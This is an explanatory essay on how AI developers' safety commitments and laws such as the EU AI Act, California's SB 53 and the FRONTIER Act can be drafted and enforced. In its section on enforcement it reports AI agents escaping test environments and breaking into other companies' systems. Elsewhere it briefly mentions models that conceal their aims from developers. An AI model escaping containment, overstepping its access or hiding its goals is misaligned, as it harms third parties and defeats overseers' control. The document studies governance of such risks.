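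Wang and colleagues fault the design of the companies' public commitments because nobody created a way to monitor what the companies did or to tell the public about it. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend that each commitment apply only to companies whose business it fits, and that companies publish what they have done, for instance in a report six months after signing.

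The scores by Stelling and colleagues are more recent, but they cover different promises, so comparing the two studies doesn't show whether companies have improved. There is even less evidence on what companies actually do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, notes that few outsiders have assessed whether developers follow their own frameworks, partly because no standardized external audits exist.

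### Elements that disappear in a revision

A revised framework can drop the trigger from a requirement that was previously complete. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for models that were "substantially accelerating" AI research, giving as an example a doubling of the pace of 2020–2024. Although the company's announcement of the next version described its capability levels as "sharpened", that version compared the pace only with "historical rates" and gave no number or baseline years.

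This example comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of twelve revisions by seven developers. Zhu compared each commitment with its counterpart in the next version and checked whether the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would have alerted a reader to the change. For 64 percent of the significant changes in the eight revisions that came with an account, readers could not have learned from it what had changed and in which direction. For about half of these, the account at least mentioned the general topic.

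Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies left 70 percent of weakenings unexplained, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. They also added 173 new commitments to their frameworks.

Language models did much of the coding, and no one besides Zhu coded the changes independently. When other models repeated part of the work, they often disagreed about whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64 percent figure is rough. The finding that most changes were weakenings held up better.

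California requires a large developer to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change to its framework. Zhu would also require a list of every changed commitment and the direction of each change. A marked-up copy of the text would also work, and Anthropic has published one for most of its revisions, though not for its largest. A drafter could also keep the old wording in force until the developer publishes the list.

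### Rewriting one clause

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the release of a model with High capability only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say how small the risk must be. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the wording may soon change (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). The drafts below apply the clause to biology, with invented details.

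The first draft settles when the requirement applies and what kinds of safeguard it covers:

> Before anyone outside OpenAI can use a new model, including in a preview, OpenAI decides whether the model has High capability in biology. If OpenAI cannot rule this out, it treats the model as High. It then makes the safeguards resistant to attack, monitors use of the model, and limits risky functions to vetted users.

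OpenAI's framework already describes all three safeguards as aims. The company has also acted before a risk was confirmed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so it paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Under this draft, OpenAI could no longer try a model quietly with a few customers, and it would sometimes restrict a model that later proved harmless.

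"Resistant to attack" still has no clear meaning. The second draft adds a test:

> An outside team spends twenty working days looking for ways around the safeguards. It then uses the best methods it has found to make 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI may release the model only if no more than 10 of the answers are useful, in the opinion of at least two out of three independent biologists.

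The number of requests matters as much as the 1 percent limit. Suppose the safeguards fail 2 percent of the time, twice what the draft allows, and that each request is an independent trial. With 100 requests and a limit of one useful answer, the model would pass about 40 percent of the time. With 1,000 requests and a limit of ten, it would pass about 1 percent of the time.

This draft takes away much more flexibility. OpenAI could no longer release a model to a dozen trusted hospitals if it fails on 15 requests, even if the release would be safe. A new safeguard that works in a way the test doesn't measure would not help OpenAI comply. The limit of ten is also a guess about how much risk is tolerable, a decision the original wording let OpenAI postpone.

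The third draft supplies the remaining elements:

> OpenAI's head of safety signs the results at least five working days before release. OpenAI keeps the requests, the answers and the outside team's report for five years, and gives them to California's attorney general within ten days of being asked. The only exception is a release that a federal agency asks for in writing during an emergency. OpenAI reports any such release to the attorney general within 72 hours.

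An attorney general could now establish a breach from a signature, the dates and a count of useful answers. OpenAI would have to wait five days even when a rival had just launched, and it would have to store evidence that might be used against it in court. An update that fixed a serious security flaw would also have to wait if it counted as a new model, because the requirement has no exception for security fixes.

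The test will go out of date long before the duties to sign and keep records do, so a drafter could put the number of requests and the passing score in a separate schedule and set a fixed date each year for revising them.

### When no reliable test exists

The second draft works only if people trust the test. No trusted test exists for some hazards, such as a model that conceals its aims from its developer. A requirement can instead oblige the developer to argue in writing that the model is safe and to wait until someone else accepts the argument.

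Engineers call such a document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and fields from healthcare to high-rise building safety have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. A developer might argue that the model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try.

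A requirement only to write a safety case would be easy to meet and would achieve little. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. The requirement therefore has to specify who judges the safety case and what happens if they are not persuaded.

Company frameworks usually let the company judge its own safety decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that AI laboratories write their own voluntary commitments, choose the criteria for evaluating them, and need not justify their safety decisions to any outside forum. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development. It adds that an internal advisory group "may"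 review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. An outsider who found that neither group had looked at a particular decision could not call the omission a breach.

A requirement for Arden might read as follows:

> Before Arden lets a model change the company's own training software without human approval, it submits a safety case to a panel of three people appointed by the state. In the safety case, Arden states what could go wrong, why it thinks this will not happen, which assumptions its argument depends on, and what evidence would prove it wrong. The panel answers in writing, with reasons, within thirty working days. Arden does not proceed unless the panel accepts the argument.

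People can easily check whether Arden submitted the document, whether the panel accepted it, and whether Arden waited, even though they may disagree for years about whether the model is safe. The panel is now responsible for judging the vague part of the requirement. It can still be wrong, and its members may be too easily persuaded if they hope to work for Arden one day.

The last sentence of the clause treats the panel's silence as a refusal, which gives Arden a reason to keep its argument brief and clear. If silence counted as approval, Arden could submit 3,000 pages and hope that the panel ran out of time. Under this rule, a timid panel could block everything by never answering, so the draft sets a deadline and requires the panel to explain itself. Arden could go to court if the panel missed the deadline.

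Feakins and colleagues would probably find the clause too narrow because it requires the argument at only one point. They criticize AI researchers for treating a safety case as something to prepare once a model is ready for release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They also object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, since the method depends on adapting the argument to each system.

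Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, has a different objection: he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of building a case for safety. The clause partly addresses this by requiring Arden to say what would prove its case wrong, but the company still chooses which evidence to present. A drafter could let the panel order further experiments. The drafter could also require Arden to begin the safety case before training and resubmit it whenever the model gains new tools or a new task.

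## Who fills in the details of a general duty

The panel in Arden's clause would judge one company's safety case. A legislature that imposes a general duty on a whole industry must leave the details to someone with a wider remit. It can rely on a code of practice, a technical standards body, guidance from the regulator, or the companies themselves.

### Four possible authors

| Who writes the detail | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Exposure to industry influence |
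|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters of a code of practice | Experts wrote the EU's Code in under a year | Good if the drafters are specialists and can question developers | Depends on a public body approving the text | Considerable, because companies can refuse to sign |
| A technical standards body | Often years | Strong in engineering, weaker in law | Formal procedures, but no voters to answer to | High, because company employees help write the text |
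| The regulator | Months, if it has the staff | Depends on whom it can hire | Good, since it answers to elected officials | Moderate, through lobbying and reliance on companies' information |
| Each company | Immediate | Knows its own models best | Weak | Complete |

Standards bodies struggle most with speed. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* attributes their slowness partly to small budgets and to members from industry, who have reasons to keep the wording loose. It also says that engineers think about how systems fail and how to test them, while lawyers think about responsibility and due process, and that few people know both fields well, a problem more money would not solve. The EU AI Act, for example, requires certain AI systems to be accurate, secure and open to effective human oversight. If the most accurate design is one that people cannot effectively oversee, someone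 has to decide which requirement takes priority. The Act leaves that decision to technical specifications that do not exist yet.

A regulator's guidance can work well for a while. American employment law forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but the statute does not explain how to measure a disparity. In 1978, federal agencies issued guidelines on how to compare pass rates, how large a gap should cause concern, and how an employer can show that a test predicts job performance. The agencies had paper-and-pencil tests in mind. According to Just Security, no agency has produced an equivalent for machine-learning hiring tools, so the companies using these tools now decide for themselves what the old guidelines mean.

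A bill can also lose support if it leaves the detail to a regulator. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, defined "high-impact" systems in general terms and left the rest to regulations that a government department would write later. Critics in industry, labour organisations and universities objected that they couldn't evaluate rules that hadn't been written yet, and the bill died in 2025.

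California's SB 53 avoided the wait by letting large developers write their own frameworks. Just Security's test for such arrangements is whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. SB 53 only partly meets that test. The attorney general can check whether a developer follows its framework, but the law provides few standards for judging the framework itself.

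### From the AI Act to a developer's framework

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

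These duties leave open how much testing is enough and how small the remaining risk must be. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly answers both questions in its Safety and Security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework, define measurable levels of risk, and explain which levels it will accept. It also agrees to report on each model it puts on the market to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

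Suppose Arden signs the Code. Under the Act, it must evaluate its new model and reduce systemic risks. Under the Code, it must also define measurable levels of biological risk and give outside evaluators enough time (the Code recommends twenty days). Arden itself then decides that its safeguards start when the model scores 60 percent on a virology test. If Arden gives the evaluators only eight days, the Commission can compare that with the recommended twenty. But the Code gives no figure for the virology test, so if 60 percent is much too high, the Commission has to dispute Arden's written reasons.

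So the Code fills in part of the duty and leaves the rest to the developer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act covers relatively little. But they warn that the discretion left to providers, together with industry's role in writing technical standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

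A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. The Commission can still find that a signatory has breached the Act, so the Code is not a full safe harbour.

A company that declined to sign the Code can comply with the Act by other means, but in practice it may still be judged against the Code. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". A company could reply that its duty comes from the Act, and that the Act does not require it to match a voluntary document chapter by chapter.

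OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code, and Meta signed none of it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective measures and impose fines. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, and that people can report suspected breaches through a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool.

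The Office used its powers within the month. Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, which had little to do with safety, the Office asked more than 30 companies for a summary of their training content and an account of how they follow EU copyright law. These companies had not published a summary or joined the Office's informal talks about compliance.

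A smaller set dealt with safety and security. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had asked how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on the market.

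The difference in numbers is what one would expect from the wording. Anyone can look online for a training summary, so the Office could quickly list the companies that had none. Judging whether a company's outside testing was adequate takes a long correspondence, and in November the Office was still analysing the replies.

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, a European Commission spokesman said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, and the Commission disclosed that it was building its own secure test environments. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen convened the expert panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents.

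A few days later, Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed the Euronews report as news that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen's own account in November went less far. She said the Commission had sent the two companies further questions on Friday 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. She added that the first step is always a request for information and that an investigation could follow.

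*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission's action as questioning on 24 November. By early December, the Commission appears to have taken no formal step beyond its questions of 6 November. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the models itself.

Virkkunen's account also shows a weakness in the duty to report incidents, since a short deadline is of little use if the developer never notices the incident. She told the journalists that both companies had filed reports, yet the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason she gave was that companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

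### When the detail does not arrive

The EU turned to technical standards bodies for another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or governments use to decide on benefits. Providers have to make these systems accurate, robust and open to human oversight. They were supposed to certify the systems against harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write to support a law.

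The bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, so the Commission proposed delaying the rules. Amendments have since moved the start for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028. Regulators cannot enforce these requirements before these dates.

If the EU had kept the original date and enforced the general wording, each provider would have had no specification to consult. It would have decided for itself what "accurate" meant and recorded the answer in its own files. The Just Security article predicts that such files will matter a great deal in court, because the first judges to hear a case will have little else to go by. As an example of the danger, it cites the Dutch tax administration, which used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Nobody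 had published an acceptable error rate, so the administration had no external limit that required it to stop.

The duties on general-purpose models began on time, partly because of the Code. By the time the Commission could enforce them, signatories had been working with a detailed text for a year. But the Code's drafters had an easier job than the standards bodies. They wrote for a few dozen companies and could let each one set the difficult thresholds itself, while the standards bodies have to write specifications that thousands of providers can test against.

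A legislature can prepare for late standards by naming a substitute. For instance, if the standards body has published nothing by a fixed date, the regulator's guidance could apply until the standards are published. The guidance might be crude, but providers would know what to follow and the duty would start on schedule.

### Whether the duties reach a model still in testing

OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model at that stage.

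Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, reads the Act narrowly. He argues that it generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release, so the rules may not apply at all to an incident during a controlled test. The text supports him, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market.

The Commission's position is broader. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The text of the rules offers some support for this view too, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions and the duty to reduce systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development.

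Huijts seems to have the stronger argument about the wording, because "testing in real-world conditions" suggests a planned trial, and nobody at OpenAI planned the break-in. The official's reading also has a practical drawback, because safeguards against an escape have to be in place before it happens, when the official agrees that no rules apply. That reading could still give developers another reason to prevent an escape, if they expect to face the AI Office afterward.

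According to Punto Informatico, the official's broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. Until that reading is settled, the companies can contest any finding about these incidents without discussing whether their safeguards were good enough.

### Two American proposals

A drafter can prevent this kind of dispute with a few words. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier developers, expressly covers a developer's internal use of its models. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July. Its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat who helped write it.

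The FRONTIER Act would have three parties fill in the details. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would then write the frameworks. For the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed private verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods when applying for a licence, and the Under Secretary would approve them by granting the licence.

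The verifiers would be applying a very general duty, because they would have to decide whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. Two verifiers could examine the same model with different methods and disagree, and a developer would have a reason to hire the more lenient one. The bill tries to limit this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

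Even a firm verdict from a verifier would have limited direct effect. The bill lists penalties for developers that fail to hire a verifier, refuse it access or ignore its report, but not for those whose safeguards are found inadequate. The Under Secretary's rules could make corrections compulsory in some circumstances, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the clear duties surrounding the assessment would be easier to enforce than the general duty being assessed.

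OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, would have a public body write more of the details. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would develop common standards for technical assessments and certify the outside assessors. Once it had enough staff, it would also evaluate the most capable models before release. Developers would still write their own frameworks. They would also make the final decision on release, because CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model.

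If CAISI missed its deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty, whereas Arden's clause treated the panel's silence as a refusal. Congress would therefore weaken the requirement if it underfunded CAISI, even without amending it. OpenAI asks for funding and staff to come first, and it wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that fail to meet their obligations. But the blueprint's requirement to report incidents covers "deployed models", so it could leave out an escape during testing like the one in July.

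Government delays could also cause problems under the FRONTIER Act. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment, even if the Under Secretary had not finished the rules. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client, so it would never begin if the department licensed none.

Both proposals would affect the state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that regulate the same risks, once a comprehensive federal law exists. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the original package would have federalized the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than itself. *November 2026 US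 Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

In early December the bill, H.R. 9925, was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November, but there is no sign that one took place. Democrats will take over the committee in January, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

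## Getting rival developers to treat a standard as binding

Safeguards take time and money. If a developer delays a model for two months of testing, it loses few customers when its rivals delay theirs too, but it may lose many when they don't. A developer's willingness to comply with a safety standard therefore depends partly on whether it expects its rivals to comply.

### A game between two developers

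Suppose Arden has one rival, Corran. Each company decides whether to keep its safeguards or skip them, without knowing what the other will do. In the table, the first number in each cell is what Arden gets and the second is what Corran gets, counting profit, reputation and the risk of a disaster.

| | Corran keeps safeguards | Corran skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Arden keeps safeguards | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
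| Arden skips them | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Arden thinks there is a probability p that Corran will keep its safeguards, Arden can expect 4p from keeping its own and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from skipping them. Keeping them is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least two thirds. At 60 percent, Arden expects 2.4 from keeping its safeguards and 2.6 from skipping them, so it skips them, although it would be better off if both companies kept theirs. Economists call this an assurance game, because to keep its safeguards, each company needs only assurance that the other will do the same.

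Now suppose that a company that alone skips its safeguards gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a head start would bring it a lasting lead. Arden can then expect 2 + 3p from skipping, which is more than the 4p it can expect from keeping its safeguards, whatever the value of p. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it, because Arden would skip its safeguards to get 5 rather than 4 even if it were certain that Corran would keep its own.

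A sanction can give Arden a reason to keep its safeguards. If any company that skips them loses an amount s, Arden keeps them when p, the probability it assigns to Corran complying, is at least 2 − s. A sanction of 1 leaves Arden indifferent even if it fully trusts Corran. With a sanction of 1.5, Arden must think Corran is at least 50% likely to comply, and above 2 it complies whatever it expects Corran to do. These are expected sanctions, so if only one breach in three is punished, the penalty must exceed 3 before trust in Corran can affect Arden's choice.

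The same companies may face an assurance game over one safeguard and a prisoner's dilemma over another. Filtering out questions about pathogens is fairly cheap, and a rival would gain little by not doing it. But a company that paused the training of a model that could speed up all later research might lose its place in the industry.

### How vague wording lowers confidence

Arden has to judge Corran partly by its record. Suppose that Arden is 60 percent confident in Corran before Corran's next release, and outsiders then examine the release and find no breach. If the requirement is clear enough for them to catch nine breaches in ten, Arden's confidence should rise to 94 percent. If it is so vague that they would catch only one in ten, Arden's confidence should rise to 62.5 percent. That is still below the two thirds Arden needs in the assurance game, so Arden skips its safeguards even if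 Corran has been careful.

Vague wording also leads to false accusations. Suppose Arden is 80 percent confident that a company is careful, and that critics accuse a careful company after 30 percent of its releases and a careless one after 50 percent. Two accusations in a row would lower Arden's confidence to 59 percent.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to a dispute over what its safety framework required. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity but argued that the framework was ambiguous and required certain safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before the release, so a rival could not tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

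### Enforcement without a central enforcer

In 2012, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast examined how people could enforce rules without police or a state. In their model, two buyers regularly pay a seller in advance. The seller can sometimes cut costs in a way that makes the goods worthless to one of them. Only a boycott by both buyers would hurt the seller enough to prevent this. But each buyer has its own idea of what counts as cheating, which nobody else can predict. As a result, neither buyer knows when to join the other's boycott, and the seller doesn't know what to avoid.

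Hadfield and Weingast solve this with an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or acceptable but has no power to punish anyone. Merchant guilds and village elders have served as such institutions. When the institution finds that the seller has cheated one buyer, both buyers stop buying from the seller for one period.

The buyer who wasn't cheated has a selfish reason to join the boycott. If it refuses, the seller and the other buyer conclude that it no longer finds the arrangement worthwhile, so they stop expecting boycotts and the cheating resumes. Suppose a buyer earns 2 per period when the seller cheats freely and 4 when the seller never cheats. By joining a boycott, the buyer gives up 2 once and protects a gain of 2 in every later period. If the institution recognized only half of what this buyer considers cheating, the gain would be 1 per period, and the buyer would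 still recover its loss after two periods.

For this to work, the classifications have to be public, stable, and general enough for people to predict the next one. A single recognized authority also has to resolve unclear cases. If a buyer fails to join a boycott under ambiguous rules, the others can't tell whether it has abandoned the arrangement or read the case differently. Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an order is possible, but they do not model how it would arise, and they only conjecture how much ambiguity it could withstand.

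Large customers, cloud providers and skilled employees could punish AI developers in this way. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing a small example. When recruits say they joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

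The small number of AI developers and major customers fits the model, in which each buyer's participation is essential. But the model also assumes that everyone can see what the seller did and that its cheating hurts the buyers themselves. A developer can cut a test short in private, and this mostly endangers people who are not its customers. A customer might even be pleased to get the AI system sooner. AI also lacks an institution whose classifications customers and rivals all accept.

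### Cheap rules as signals

Even with such an institution, companies would need to know whether others were still willing to punish breaches. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) simulates how members of a group might find this out. It distinguishes important rules, such as speed limits, from "silly" rules, such as dress codes, that can be broken without directly harming anyone.

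Each simulated group has 100 members. In every encounter, one member is the potential victim, another is a bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. The outsider obeys only if the bystander punishes violations. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Members who punish give up a small amount in every encounter to show that they do, and anyone can leave the group for a payoff of zero. Ignoring that small amount, a member expects to gain by staying only if more than half the members punish.

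Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three hypotheses, running 1,000 groups for each combination of settings:

- When members were already confident that 60 percent of the group punished, silly rules only added costs. At a cost of 0.02 per encounter, groups with many silly rules quickly collapsed. With nine silly encounters for every important one, a punisher would pay 0.2 in signalling costs for each important encounter, which brings a member only 0.1 on average.
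- When members still expected 60 percent but were very unsure, one meeting with a bystander who didn't punish would lower their estimate to 40 percent. Silly rules helped here if signalling was cheap. About 75 percent of the groups with nine silly encounters per important one survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilized, if they survived at all.
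- When the share of punishers had really fallen to 40 percent, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner. This was better for their members, who would have lost by staying.

Silly rules helped in the last two cases because members could watch bystanders' behaviour without risking a loss. A follow-up, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), applies the idea to artificial agents that learn from experience.

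California's requirement to publish the languages a model supports does little for safety, but it could serve as a signal of this kind. If the attorney general promptly pursued a company that left out the list, its rivals would learn that her office was checking compliance. They would still learn less than the members of the simulated groups. In the simulation, anyone who punishes trivial violations also punishes serious ones, but an attorney general who can check a web page in a minute may never discover a skipped test. A developer could also publish every list on time to appear trustworthy while neglecting expensive safeguards. And a handful of developers releasing a few models a year would have far fewer chances to observe each other than 100 members who meet constantly.

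A drafter can make the signal more informative by choosing rules that are easy to follow and draw on the same records as the important ones. For example, the standard could require Arden to publish the dates when outside testing began and ended. This would take Arden almost no effort, and a false date would give investigators a reason to look at the testing itself.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

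Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it published in 2023, committed the company to act regardless of what its rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

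Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not. It describes this change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, that developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier, and the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

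In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons, including unclear thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also blamed slow government action and said that some safeguards it had envisaged might be impossible for one company to implement.

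Within months of the earlier policy's publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Anthropic found that its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse were affordable. One would expect rivals to follow in an assurance game, where a visible commitment by one company makes it safer for others to do the same. But if a company gets 5 by skipping alone, Corran learns from an unconditional promise by Arden only that it can get the 5. Anthropic removed that opportunity by making its promise conditional, but it also gave its rivals less reason to expect restraint from it.

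Version 3.0 contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
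| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay if Anthropic is level with one careful rival and one careless one. The condition in the second row is hard to meet because it applies to every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors and Anthropic were 90 percent sure that each one met the condition, independently of the others, it would be only 59 percent sure that all five did. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. It says the commitments will help to the extent that other developers also invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety work. The July version of the policy still included the competitor appendix.

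Gallagher quotes a 2024 warning from Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient. She also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Gallagher worries that other companies will follow Anthropic in reducing their commitments, but she thinks the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic.

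Others had perhaps read more into the pledge than it contained. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Fear of less careful rivals could also have led developers to weaken many of the commitments that Zhu counted, but so could finding that the commitments were badly designed. Anthropic gave both kinds of reason.

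### After "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

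The most definite mutual commitment was to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic made this pledge, and Altman matched it in September. OpenAI partly kept his promise on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four outside groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that they had less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

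Amodei's broader call to slow down did not include an agreed speed. On 30 November, he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though it exempted safety and security work.

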